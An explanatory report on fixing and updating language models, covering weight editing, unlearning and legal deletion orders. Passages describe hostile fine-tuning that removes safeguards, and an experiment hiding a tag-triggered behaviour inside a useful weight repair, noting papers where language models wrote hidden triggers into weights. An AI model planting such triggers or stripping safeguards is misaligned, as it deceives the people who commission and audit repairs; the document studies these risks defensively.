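Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to make their safeguards hard to remove. One of these defences, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without the defence. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a deliberately limited attack. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 after careful tuning, though it failed against the full-strength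 attack. Defences like these may be worth having against careless modification, even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning commonly report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other teams tested them, the best lasted for several hundred training steps, or updates to the weights. Standard safety training and unlearning often failed within dozens of steps.

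Filtering the original training data has produced more durable results, because an attacker can't uncover what a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appeared to withstand a greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Casper and colleagues report that this resistance lasted for thousands of steps and that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

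Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge, such as those relevant to biological weapons. It has done little to make models less toxic or more likely to refuse, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. A model can also look up what it doesn't know. One that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main obstacle may be finding suitable data.

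Filtering also doesn't work as a patch, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release would have to train a new model from scratch, and the old one would remain available.

### What a signature proves

A developer can at least help users tell a genuine correction from a fake by signing each release. The developer computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the secret key signed it.

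Signing matters for small patches because a harmful one looks much like a helpful one. Arif's 50 vectors made models refuse, while Lin's 20 made them stop refusing, and nobody could tell them apart by reading the numbers. A signed release should also give the hash of the weights the patch was made for, since the same vectors may have a quite different effect on another model.

Like a bare hash, a signature doesn't prove that the file is safe or that anyone uses it. A company could download and check a signed patch, keep it on a server as evidence, and run the model without it. Altered weights will fail the developer's check, but whoever altered them can still share them unsigned or sign them with another key.

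Other methods trace where a model came from. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are identifying marks in a model's weights or answers, and statistical techniques that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. These could help a hosting site identify the model a harmful variant descends from. But some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so users can switch them off. Comparing weights requires a copy of the variant. The original developer could not use any of these methods to find out who is running a model on a private computer.

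Because so little can be enforced after an open-weight model is published, a developer's best opportunity to correct it is before release. Casper and colleagues suggest giving people limited access first, while the developer can still change the weights or cancel the release. They also want developers to test how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such tests before release.

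## Weight edits: how they work, what they disturb and what they can hide

Safety patches and adapters shift a model's behaviour across many kinds of request, but sometimes a developer wants to correct a single fact, such as who is prime minister after a change of leader. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the researcher Eric Mitchell describes two ways this can go wrong, using the example of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. If the change is too narrow, the model names Sunak only in reply to one exact wording of the question, and if it is too broad, the model may also name him as prime minister of India.

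Weight editing is meant to avoid both errors by calculating which weights to change and by how much. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), dates from 2022, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran each sentence in three ways:

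1. In a clean run, they recorded the model's activations.
2. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one clean activation, then checked how much of the answer's probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation around the 15th of the model's 48 layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the average to 15.0%. Further runs pointed to one part of these middle layers, the feed-forward network, which ends in a weight matrix W.

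Meng and colleagues treat the weight matrix W as a store of facts. Its input is a key, k, which represents a subject, and its output is a value, v = Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor has to change W so that the Space Needle's key returns a value that leads to that answer.

They find the key, k\*, by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations. They then search for a value, v\*, that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The penalty helps preserve the model's knowledge that the Space Needle is a tower. Neither step changes the model's weights.

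### The update on a two-by-two matrix

The edited matrix Ŵ must return v\* for k\*, and it should disturb the values of other keys as little as possible. ROME does this with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the current one, and C describes which keys the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Because the change has rank one, a developer could also store it separately as a LoRA adapter of the smallest size.

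Real matrices have thousands of rows, but two are enough to show how this works. With a semicolon between the rows, let

W = [2 1; 0 1], k\* = (1, 1), v\* = (1, 3)

At present W returns (3, 1) for k\*, so the gap is (−2, 2). If C treats all keys alike, C⁻¹k\* is just (1, 1), and the denominator is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. That makes Λ = (−1, 1), and

Ŵ = [2 1; 0 1] + [−1 −1; 1 1] = [1 0; 1 2]

The key (1, 1) now returns (1, 3), as the editor wanted. The key (1, −1), which is at a right angle to k\*, still returns (1, −1). But the key (1, 0) partly overlaps with k\*, so its value has changed from (2, 0) to (1, 1). If that key belonged to another landmark, the edit would have changed what the model retrieves about it.

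C steers this damage towards keys that the layer rarely receives. If (1, 0) turns up four times as often as (0, 1), then C = [4 0; 0 1], and the formula gives

Ŵ = [1.6 −0.6; 0.4 2.6]

The edited key still returns exactly (1, 3). The common key (1, 0) now returns (1.6, 0.4), which is much closer to its original (2, 0). As a result, the output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts more, from (1, 1) to (−0.6, 2.6). ROME therefore minimises the total disturbance across typical text, but it can still substantially disturb answers about rare subjects.

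### Many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which handles thousands together. MEMIT looks for the change with the smallest total squared error over the new facts and the old ones:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between wanted and current values, and C₀ stands for the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced the new answer for 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model produced only 21.0% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

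AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, protects existing facts more strictly. It takes a sample of keys and allows only changes that leave the values of those keys as they were. In the example, protecting (1, 0) means leaving the first column of W alone, so the editor has to use the second:

Ŵ = [2 −1; 0 3]

This returns (1, 3) for the edited key and exactly (2, 0) for the protected one, but the value of (0, 1) moves further than before. If the editor also protected (0, 1), no change would be possible and the edit would fail. A real matrix has room for far more edits and protected keys, though still a limited number.

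The protection also covers only the sampled keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model preferred the new answer for 99.3% of the edited facts and 93.4% of their rephrasings. But its score on facts about closely related subjects, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

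Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures. Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer. Generalisation is the share of related questions that it answers correctly, including rephrasings and questions that depend on the edited fact. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that it answers as it did before the edit.

If an edit teaches a model that Kostaive is a vaccine against COVID-19, asking the same question again tests reliability. Rewording it to ask which disease "the vaccine called Kostaive" protects against tests generalisation. Asking about Pandemrix, a vaccine against H1N1 flu, tests locality.

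*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured all three for several editors. The results below are for CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. False statements make a harder test because the model initially strongly prefers another answer. GRACE, listed last for each model, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps its corrections in an external lookup.

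| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | None | 0.00 | 3.42 | 100.00 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 99.35 | 46.71 | 95.91 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 99.12 | 62.58 | 98.58 |
| GPT2-XL | GRACE | 99.57 | 3.77 | 98.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.82 | 2.30 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | ROME | 99.50 | 46.07 | 99.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlphaEdit | 99.52 | 44.96 | 99.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRACE | 99.90 | 2.29 | 99.99 |

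All three editors look almost perfect if the tester only repeats the edited question, but GRACE does no better than an uncorrected model when the wording changes.

The generalisation scores depend heavily on how researchers define success. Chen and colleagues counted how often each token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely predictions. ROME's original paper reported 96.4% on rephrased CounterFact prompts, but the model only had to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

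Locality depends just as much on the choice of questions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested single edits and found that ROME cut Llama-3.1-8B's locality score from 56.7 to 23.4.

### Why the lookup misses rephrased questions

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that reached the layer when the model made a mistake. The value is a replacement activation, trained to produce the right answer. The radius sets how close a later activation must be to the key for the correction to apply. When an activation falls outside every radius, the model runs on its original weights, so GRACE is a runtime patch.

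A rephrased question can easily fall outside. Say that a stored key is (1, 1) with a radius of 0.5, and that a new wording produces the activation (1.6, 1.2). The distance between them is

√(0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.63

so the correction doesn't apply, and the user gets the old answer. A radius of 0.7 would catch this wording, but it would also catch an unrelated question at (0.5, 0.7), which is only 0.58 away. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off: a larger initial radius makes edits more general and increases interference with unrelated inputs.

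For models that generate text, GRACE takes its key from the last token of the prompt, where the activation reflects the wording of the question. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, which most rephrasings keep. This difference probably explains much of the gap between them.

GRACE's corrections are much easier to reverse, because a developer can delete one entry and restore the old behaviour exactly without changing any other correction. Mitchell compares this kind of editor to a student with a notebook of corrections in a back pocket, where 10,000 entries are less likely to get mixed up than 10,000 changes to the same weights.

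Corrections can generalise even when they are kept outside the weights. SERAC, developed by Mitchell's group, also leaves the original model unchanged, but uses a small trained model to answer questions related to an edit. After training that included 512 CounterFact examples, it scored 76.00 on generalisation with Qwen3-8B. Its locality was 88.83, well below GRACE's. GRACE's low generalisation score therefore comes from how it matches questions. A developer can choose a more flexible matcher, but it will produce more false matches.

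Neither ROME nor GRACE helped much with questions that require reasoning from an edited fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still fail to work out that visitors pay in euros. On MQuAKE, a collection of such questions, Qwen3-8B scored 25.01 on generalisation before editing, 23.90 after ROME and 25.93 after GRACE. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Paris.

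Chen and colleagues' editor, IBKE, scored 88.75 on MQuAKE. It also changes weights, but first trains on a large set of example edits, which here included 512 from MQuAKE. Without those and the matching samples from two other collections, it scored 47.85. Editors can therefore learn to extend a correction to the facts that follow from it, but much of the gain came from training on questions like those in the test.

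### What repeated edits do to a model

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on weight edits will need to make many of them. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that, as edits accumulated, ROME and MEMIT increasingly affected other facts and made models forget earlier edits. Models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT.

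AlphaEdit lasts longer, but Suresh and Hariharan found that it deteriorated after about 5,000 edits. It stayed stable up to 3,000, the most its developers had tried. Its advantage also carried over unevenly to newer model families. After many edits, models did worse on tests of general reading and common sense, and their refusals became less reliable. A developer correcting dates and names could therefore weaken a safety behaviour by accident, and checking only the corrected facts would not reveal it.

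Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They break each weight matrix into components ordered by size, as Youssef and colleagues did to reverse single-fact edits. They find that a model's general abilities depend closely on the largest components, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Single edits also tend to show up in these components, which makes them easier to detect but may also make them harmful when a developer adds thousands more.

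Several new editors are designed to prevent this collapse. Zhang and colleagues' method protects the largest components, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports strong general performance after 20,000 edits, while the methods it was compared with declined sharply after 5,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) confines edits to a separate memory, in which the model looks up vectors for short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although paraphrase recognition declined more than the other five.

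These results come from the papers that introduced each method, and they may not hold under other conditions, as an earlier case shows. In January 2026, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reported that its editor, MOSE, preserved the general abilities of a Llama 3 model through a long series of short factual edits. By September, *ManiEdit* (2026) had tested MOSE on a Qwen2.5 model, using longer passages of free text. The model's scores on three language tasks fell substantially within 200 edits and were close to zero by 500. With two other editors, AnyEdit and RECT, the scores were close to zero after 100 edits.

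The second test used both a different model and longer edits, so it doesn't show which caused the collapse. But a developer can't assume that a limit measured with short facts on one model will hold for paragraphs of policy or medical advice on another.

### Damage that standard tests miss

A general knowledge test won't necessarily reveal the harm either. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, looked at how a model chooses between its memory and a document that software has retrieved for it. For each question, Anand compared the probabilities of the document's answer and the remembered one:

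M = log P(document's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.03, M is log 20, or about 3.0, and the model favors the document's answer. If a model judges evidence well, its M should vary widely across questions, depending on how firmly it has learned the fact and how believable the document is.

Anand made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by cautiously training a LoRA adapter, one edit at a time. Anand then tested the model on 174 unedited facts. The model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, both before and after the edits. But when the document was wrong, the spread of M shrank by 36%. Random changes of matching size shrank it by about 2%, so the larger drop came from the editing itself, not just the size of the change.

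The loss also appeared in ordinary answers. For each question, Anand gave the model a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits, and to 45.4% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT. Few real searches return such an even mix of good and bad documents, so the drop in normal use may well be smaller.

The paper's title describes damage without a loss of accuracy, but that is true only on the multiple-choice test, MMLU. The LoRA edits roughly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.8 to 29.0. A developer who measured perplexity as well as MMLU would have had a warning.

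In the same experiments, three of five combinations of model and editor fell to about the level of random guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit on the Qwen model, for example, scored 27.5% on questions with four choices. All three still produced every edited answer correctly, so a reliability score of 100% doesn't rule out severe damage to a model's other abilities. Anand used the editors' published settings, except for a smaller sample of text to estimate which keys each layer normally receives. The smaller sample may have hurt AlphaEdit and MEMIT.

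### Repairing code that has gone out of date

In most tests of editing, a model completes a sentence. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, studied a case closer to what a company might need. A code model keeps writing for the version of a software library it saw in training, even after the library changes. For example, when a library removes the loop setting from a function called wait_for, the model still includes it and the program fails.

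Gu and colleagues' editor, ASTRA, receives a description of the new interface and one correct program. It finds the tokens where the model goes wrong, then calculates a change that corrects them all together. To test the edits, they gave the model the task without the description and ran the code it wrote. Across three models and two programming languages, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 20.1% to 66.7%. The best alternative editor reached 48.4%. Each repair took 2.7 seconds on average.

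This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a changed sentence, because the whole program has to run. A third of the tasks still failed. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models and greater for the one-billion-weight model, where each repair altered a larger share of the network.

An edit can fix a fault by changing parts of the network that had little to do with producing it. In the same experiment, Gu and colleagues ranked the model's neurons by how much they contributed to the failure and, separately, by how well they could carry a correction. The top groups from the two rankings had an overlap score of only 0.15 to 0.20, which for groups of 100 means about 26 to 33 shared neurons. The location of an edit is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong.

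### A repair with a hidden second behaviour

The damage described so far was accidental, but in November 2026 Rodrigo Mendoza-Smith tested whether someone could deliberately hide a second behaviour inside a useful edit. Earlier that month, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could repair another model by writing directly into its weights. One repair changed only 130,188 weights, or 0.016% of the total, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. It raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

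As *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* describes, Mendoza-Smith made a second patch that changed only those same 130,188 weights. It was meant to keep the improvement in mathematics and add a harmless marker, a fixed phrase at the start of the answer. The marker was supposed to appear only when the prompt ended with a particular tag. Mendoza-Smith finished the patch before testing it on these prompts:

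| Test | Original repair | Repair with marker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 answers correct | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| School mathematics problems correct | 892 of 1,319 | 905 of 1,319 |
| Instructions followed | 171 of 283 | 167 of 283 |
| Marker with the exact tag | 0 of 283 | 268 of 283 |
| Marker with no tag | 0 of 283 | 0 of 283 |

The marker appeared on 94.7% of prompts with the tag and on none of the 283 without it. It also never appeared in 2,000 answers to the MATH-500 problems. The difference of one percentage point in mathematics was within the margin of error. (The original repair scored about three points higher here than in its first report, a gap that Mendoza-Smith could only partly explain.)

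The test of instruction following could not rule out a loss of up to 7.6 points, which was more than the five-point limit set in advance. On a second set of 284 prompts, tags that resembled the real one triggered the marker 17 times, or in 6.0% of cases. Someone testing many similar tags might therefore have found the marker by chance.

Mendoza-Smith repeated the whole process three times with a fixed recipe, for less than $10 of computing each time. In each run, the marker appeared on 56 or 57 of 64 tagged prompts, just short of the first version's 58, which was also the target. The result was clearly not a fluke of one run.

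Mendoza-Smith's experiment is convincing proof that a useful repair can also contain a hidden behaviour. It doesn't show that an AI model asked to make a repair would hide something in it, because Mendoza-Smith found the new values with an ordinary training method. The paper does cite two others from the same month in which language models wrote hidden triggers into weights.

### Why a small edit and a good score are not enough

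An edit that changes only 0.016% of a model's weights can still be large enough to hide something. Here that share is 130,188 weights, which at two bytes each take up about 260 kilobytes, as much as the plain text of a short novel.

The two-by-two matrix shows the same thing in miniature. Requiring (1, 1) to return (1, 3) settles only half of what the matrix does, since the editor can still choose any value for (1, −1). For instance,

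Ŵ = [3 −2; 4 −1]

returns (1, 3) for the first key, exactly as requested, and (5, 5) for the second, where the original returned (1, −1). Someone who tested only the first key would find nothing wrong. A language model has vastly more inputs that nobody tests.

A benchmark score has the same limitation. As with Fable 5's hidden safeguards, adding questions doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger, and guessing the trigger is rarely practical. There are about 2.8 trillion possible tags of eight lower-case letters or digits, so a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 89 years to try them all.

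Even a real gain can be misleading about what an edit did. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the unrepaired model hit the length limit 87% of the time, while the model with the marker did so about 5% of the time (19 of 376 cases). Much of the improvement seems to have come from getting the model to finish its answers, which is useful but different from teaching it mathematics.

### Comparing, detecting and reversing edits

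Someone with both the original and the edited weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly what changed and whether the edit stayed within the weights its maker declared. Mendoza-Smith's patch would pass that check because it changed the same weights as the honest repair. Comparing the values of those weights in the two repaired models would expose it, since the two models were farther apart than the honest repair and the original. But a customer who commissions a repair usually receives only one version, so they have no honest repair to compare it with.

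Once an auditor has the change, they can remove parts of it and measure the effect. Anand did this with MEMIT's edits, which altered five layers. Together, the five changes shrank the spread of M to 62% of its original value. Applied alone, each left it between 97% and 103%, so an auditor who checked one layer at a time would have judged them all harmless. Removing any one layer's change from the full edit brought the spread back only to between 79% and 85%. With five layers, testing all 32 combinations is feasible. But the method works only for behaviour that the auditor already knows how to measure, and that excludes hidden triggers.

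Looking for a trigger in the weights or activations would avoid this problem, but Mendoza-Smith didn't test whether that is possible for this patch and calls it an open question. There may also be no general solution. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone could, in principle, plant a hidden behaviour that no practical amount of computing would detect.

Reversing the edit is easier than understanding it, because a developer who has a checkpoint from before the edit can restore it. Doing so removes both the marker and the gain in mathematics. Mendoza-Smith did not test whether anyone could remove only the marker. Methods that reverse single-fact edits without a checkpoint rely on a compact change that stands out from the surrounding weights, and they were not designed to separate two behaviours in the same set of weights.

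Editing methods that store corrections separately can make them easier to remove selectively. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts edits into side memories, which are altered copies of one of the model's weight matrices. Its software tracks how often each copy gives wrong answers, deletes the worst one when errors become too frequent, and trains a replacement on the failed examples. This would be useful against edits that damage nearby facts. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier editing method was meant to teach a model that an athletics competition was launched in 2006. The edited model still got that question wrong, and it also answered "2006" when asked when a television season would come out. However, the software can delete only what its test questions expose, so a behaviour triggered only by a secret tag would survive.

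No single check is enough, so the process around an edit also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose that developers set a minimum standard for accepting an edit, release the edit gradually, monitor it, keep a way to roll it back and issue a certificate recording the change. The paper's outline of this process does not specify the scores an edit would need to pass.

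A certificate for a weight edit should identify the original weights, include the exact change and name the person or model that wrote it. It should also list tests beyond the requested improvement, covering refusals, perplexity and the use of retrieved documents. Edits have damaged all three without affecting the edited answers. An edit from an untrusted source could contain a hidden trigger even if it passed every test, so a hospital or bank that received one would do better to have someone it trusts redo the repair from the original weights.

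## When the law asks for deletion: output filters, unlearning and retraining

An edited model gives a new answer but may still hold what it learned before. This hardly matters when a developer is updating the name of a prime minister, but it matters more when someone has a legal right to have information about them deleted, or when a regulator finds that a company trained its model on data it had no right to use.

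### Two complaints about false facts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification). It also gives them the right to have their data deleted (erasure) in some cases, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. Companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay.

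The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI told him this was impossible. According to noyb, the company said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would block all information about him.

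A filter that blocks a person's name stops false claims about them, but it also stops true statements about them and about anyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also broke off at the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. It had previously claimed, falsely, that he had gone to prison for bribery.

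The second complaint was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer gave his real home town and the correct number of sons, but he had never been accused of any crime. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), the group asked Norway's data protection regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about him. It also asked the regulator to limit the processing of his data during the investigation. By then OpenAI had released a model that searched the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the false story less likely to appear again.

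Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Austria's regulator first tried conciliation, then concluded that the Schrems case was not Austria's alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish regulator also leads the Holmen case, which noyb lists as pending after a year and eight months. OpenAI has introduced a form for requesting removal of personal data, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, it would limit the damage without solving the problem.

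The Holmen case also shows why erasure and correction can need different methods. ChatGPT probably invented the murders, so there may be no document about them to remove from the training data. OpenAI could retrain a model on data that never mentions Holmen, and it might still make something up when asked about him. A model that says it doesn't know, or looks him up, would serve him better. Erasure fits better when a model has memorised something real, such as a home address.

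### Do weights contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because the model stores numerical relationships between fragments of text and holds no records about individuals. On this view, people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. An output filter might then be enough to meet a deletion request, since the weights would contain nothing to erase.

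The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, disagreed that December. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it argued that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the parameters look nothing like the original text. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from its training set, whether by extracting it or by asking ordinary questions. Regulators have to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and judge each model separately. The EDPB also recognises that extracted data may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, which is relevant to a false date of birth.

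A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model has memorised a ten-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. It will produce the whole number with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A model that had never seen the phone number and guessed each digit at random would produce it once in ten billion attempts. It is hard to argue that the first model contains no information about the number, even though nobody could find the digits by reading its weights. But many people appear in training data only once or twice, and a model may have retained nothing about them. The EDPB's case-by-case approach therefore seems more accurate than a blanket rule that models always or never contain personal data.

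Later court rulings have not settled whether a model's weights count as personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymised data is personal data depends on whether the holder can identify the people concerned. By analogy, a set of weights might count as personal data for a company that can extract names and addresses from it, but not for a company that can't.

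In two copyright rulings in November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, but the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The copyright test is whether a model contains a work, not whether it contains information about a person, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's.

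The Court of Justice could say more in a case brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The court could therefore decide the case without ruling on what the weights contain. EU member states have also approved a change to the GDPR that, according to noyb's *AI*, would create "massive loopholes" for AI.

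The EDPB says a regulator that finds unlawful processing could order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. In judging proportionality, the regulator could consider whether the company can fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that reduce risk to individuals, along with techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data after training. It does not treat either as automatically equivalent to erasure.

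### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. The remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained unlawfully. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, in which the FTC ordered the company to delete algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

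The case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, shows how such an order works. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had to delete three kinds of material:

- within 30 days, photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) made from users' biometric information without their express consent
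- within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users

The last category contains no exception for a model trained on only a few of the photos, or for users who later gave their consent. A company that had mixed Ever's photos with millions of lawful ones would still have had to delete the resulting model.

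The order required a sworn statement confirming each deletion, but no technical proof. The FTC could demand records, interview staff and have its representatives pose as customers, and the company's reporting and compliance duties were to last up to 20 years. These terms give a company good reason to tell the truth, although an inspector would still struggle to find a copy that someone had hidden. The order became final after a public comment period, according to the law firm Weil.

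The FTC later used the remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected health information from children as young as eight. The Justice Department announced a $1.5 million penalty and an order to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador describing deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". He said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem". On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Neither that settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy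 required anyone to delete data or models.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified this to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Nobody outside the company knows whether versions of those models survive elsewhere, such as with customers who had licensed them. In June, the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, 2026, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*). So the agency still orders data deletion, but its recent settlements give companies less reason to fear losing a model.

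### What unlearning tries to do

Researchers judge other removal methods against retraining from scratch without the disputed data. A retrained model can't have memorised a document that wasn't in its training data, although it may still learn the same fact from another source. Retraining a large model can take months and cost a great deal, whereas the GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, or up to three in complicated cases, so a company that receives requests every day can't retrain for each one.

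Developers can reduce the work of deletion by planning ahead. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. Removing a record then requires retraining only one of these models, but a group of small models is a poor substitute for one large language model. Keeping the data out of training takes even less work. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend filtering out unnecessary personal data, taking data from reliable sources, recording its date and checking it before training.

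Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights to imitate the effect of retraining. A common method minimises

J(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. L_forget is the average loss on the data to be removed, where the loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the text. L_retain is the loss on a sample of data the model should keep, and the developer chooses the constant λ to set how strongly training favors keeping that loss low.

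Suppose a change to the weights raises L_forget from 0.1 to 3.0 and damages other abilities a little, raising L_retain from 2.0 to 2.2. With λ at 1, J falls from 1.9 to −0.8, so training favours the change. With λ at 20, J rises from 39.9 to 41.0, so training works against it. A developer who sets λ too high to protect other abilities may therefore remove very little.

The first term also has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering J by making the unwanted text less likely, until the model produces nonsense. A later method, negative preference optimisation, reduces this problem by making smaller updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely. It adapts the preference training used in IBM's safety patches, but uses only the bad answer from each pair.

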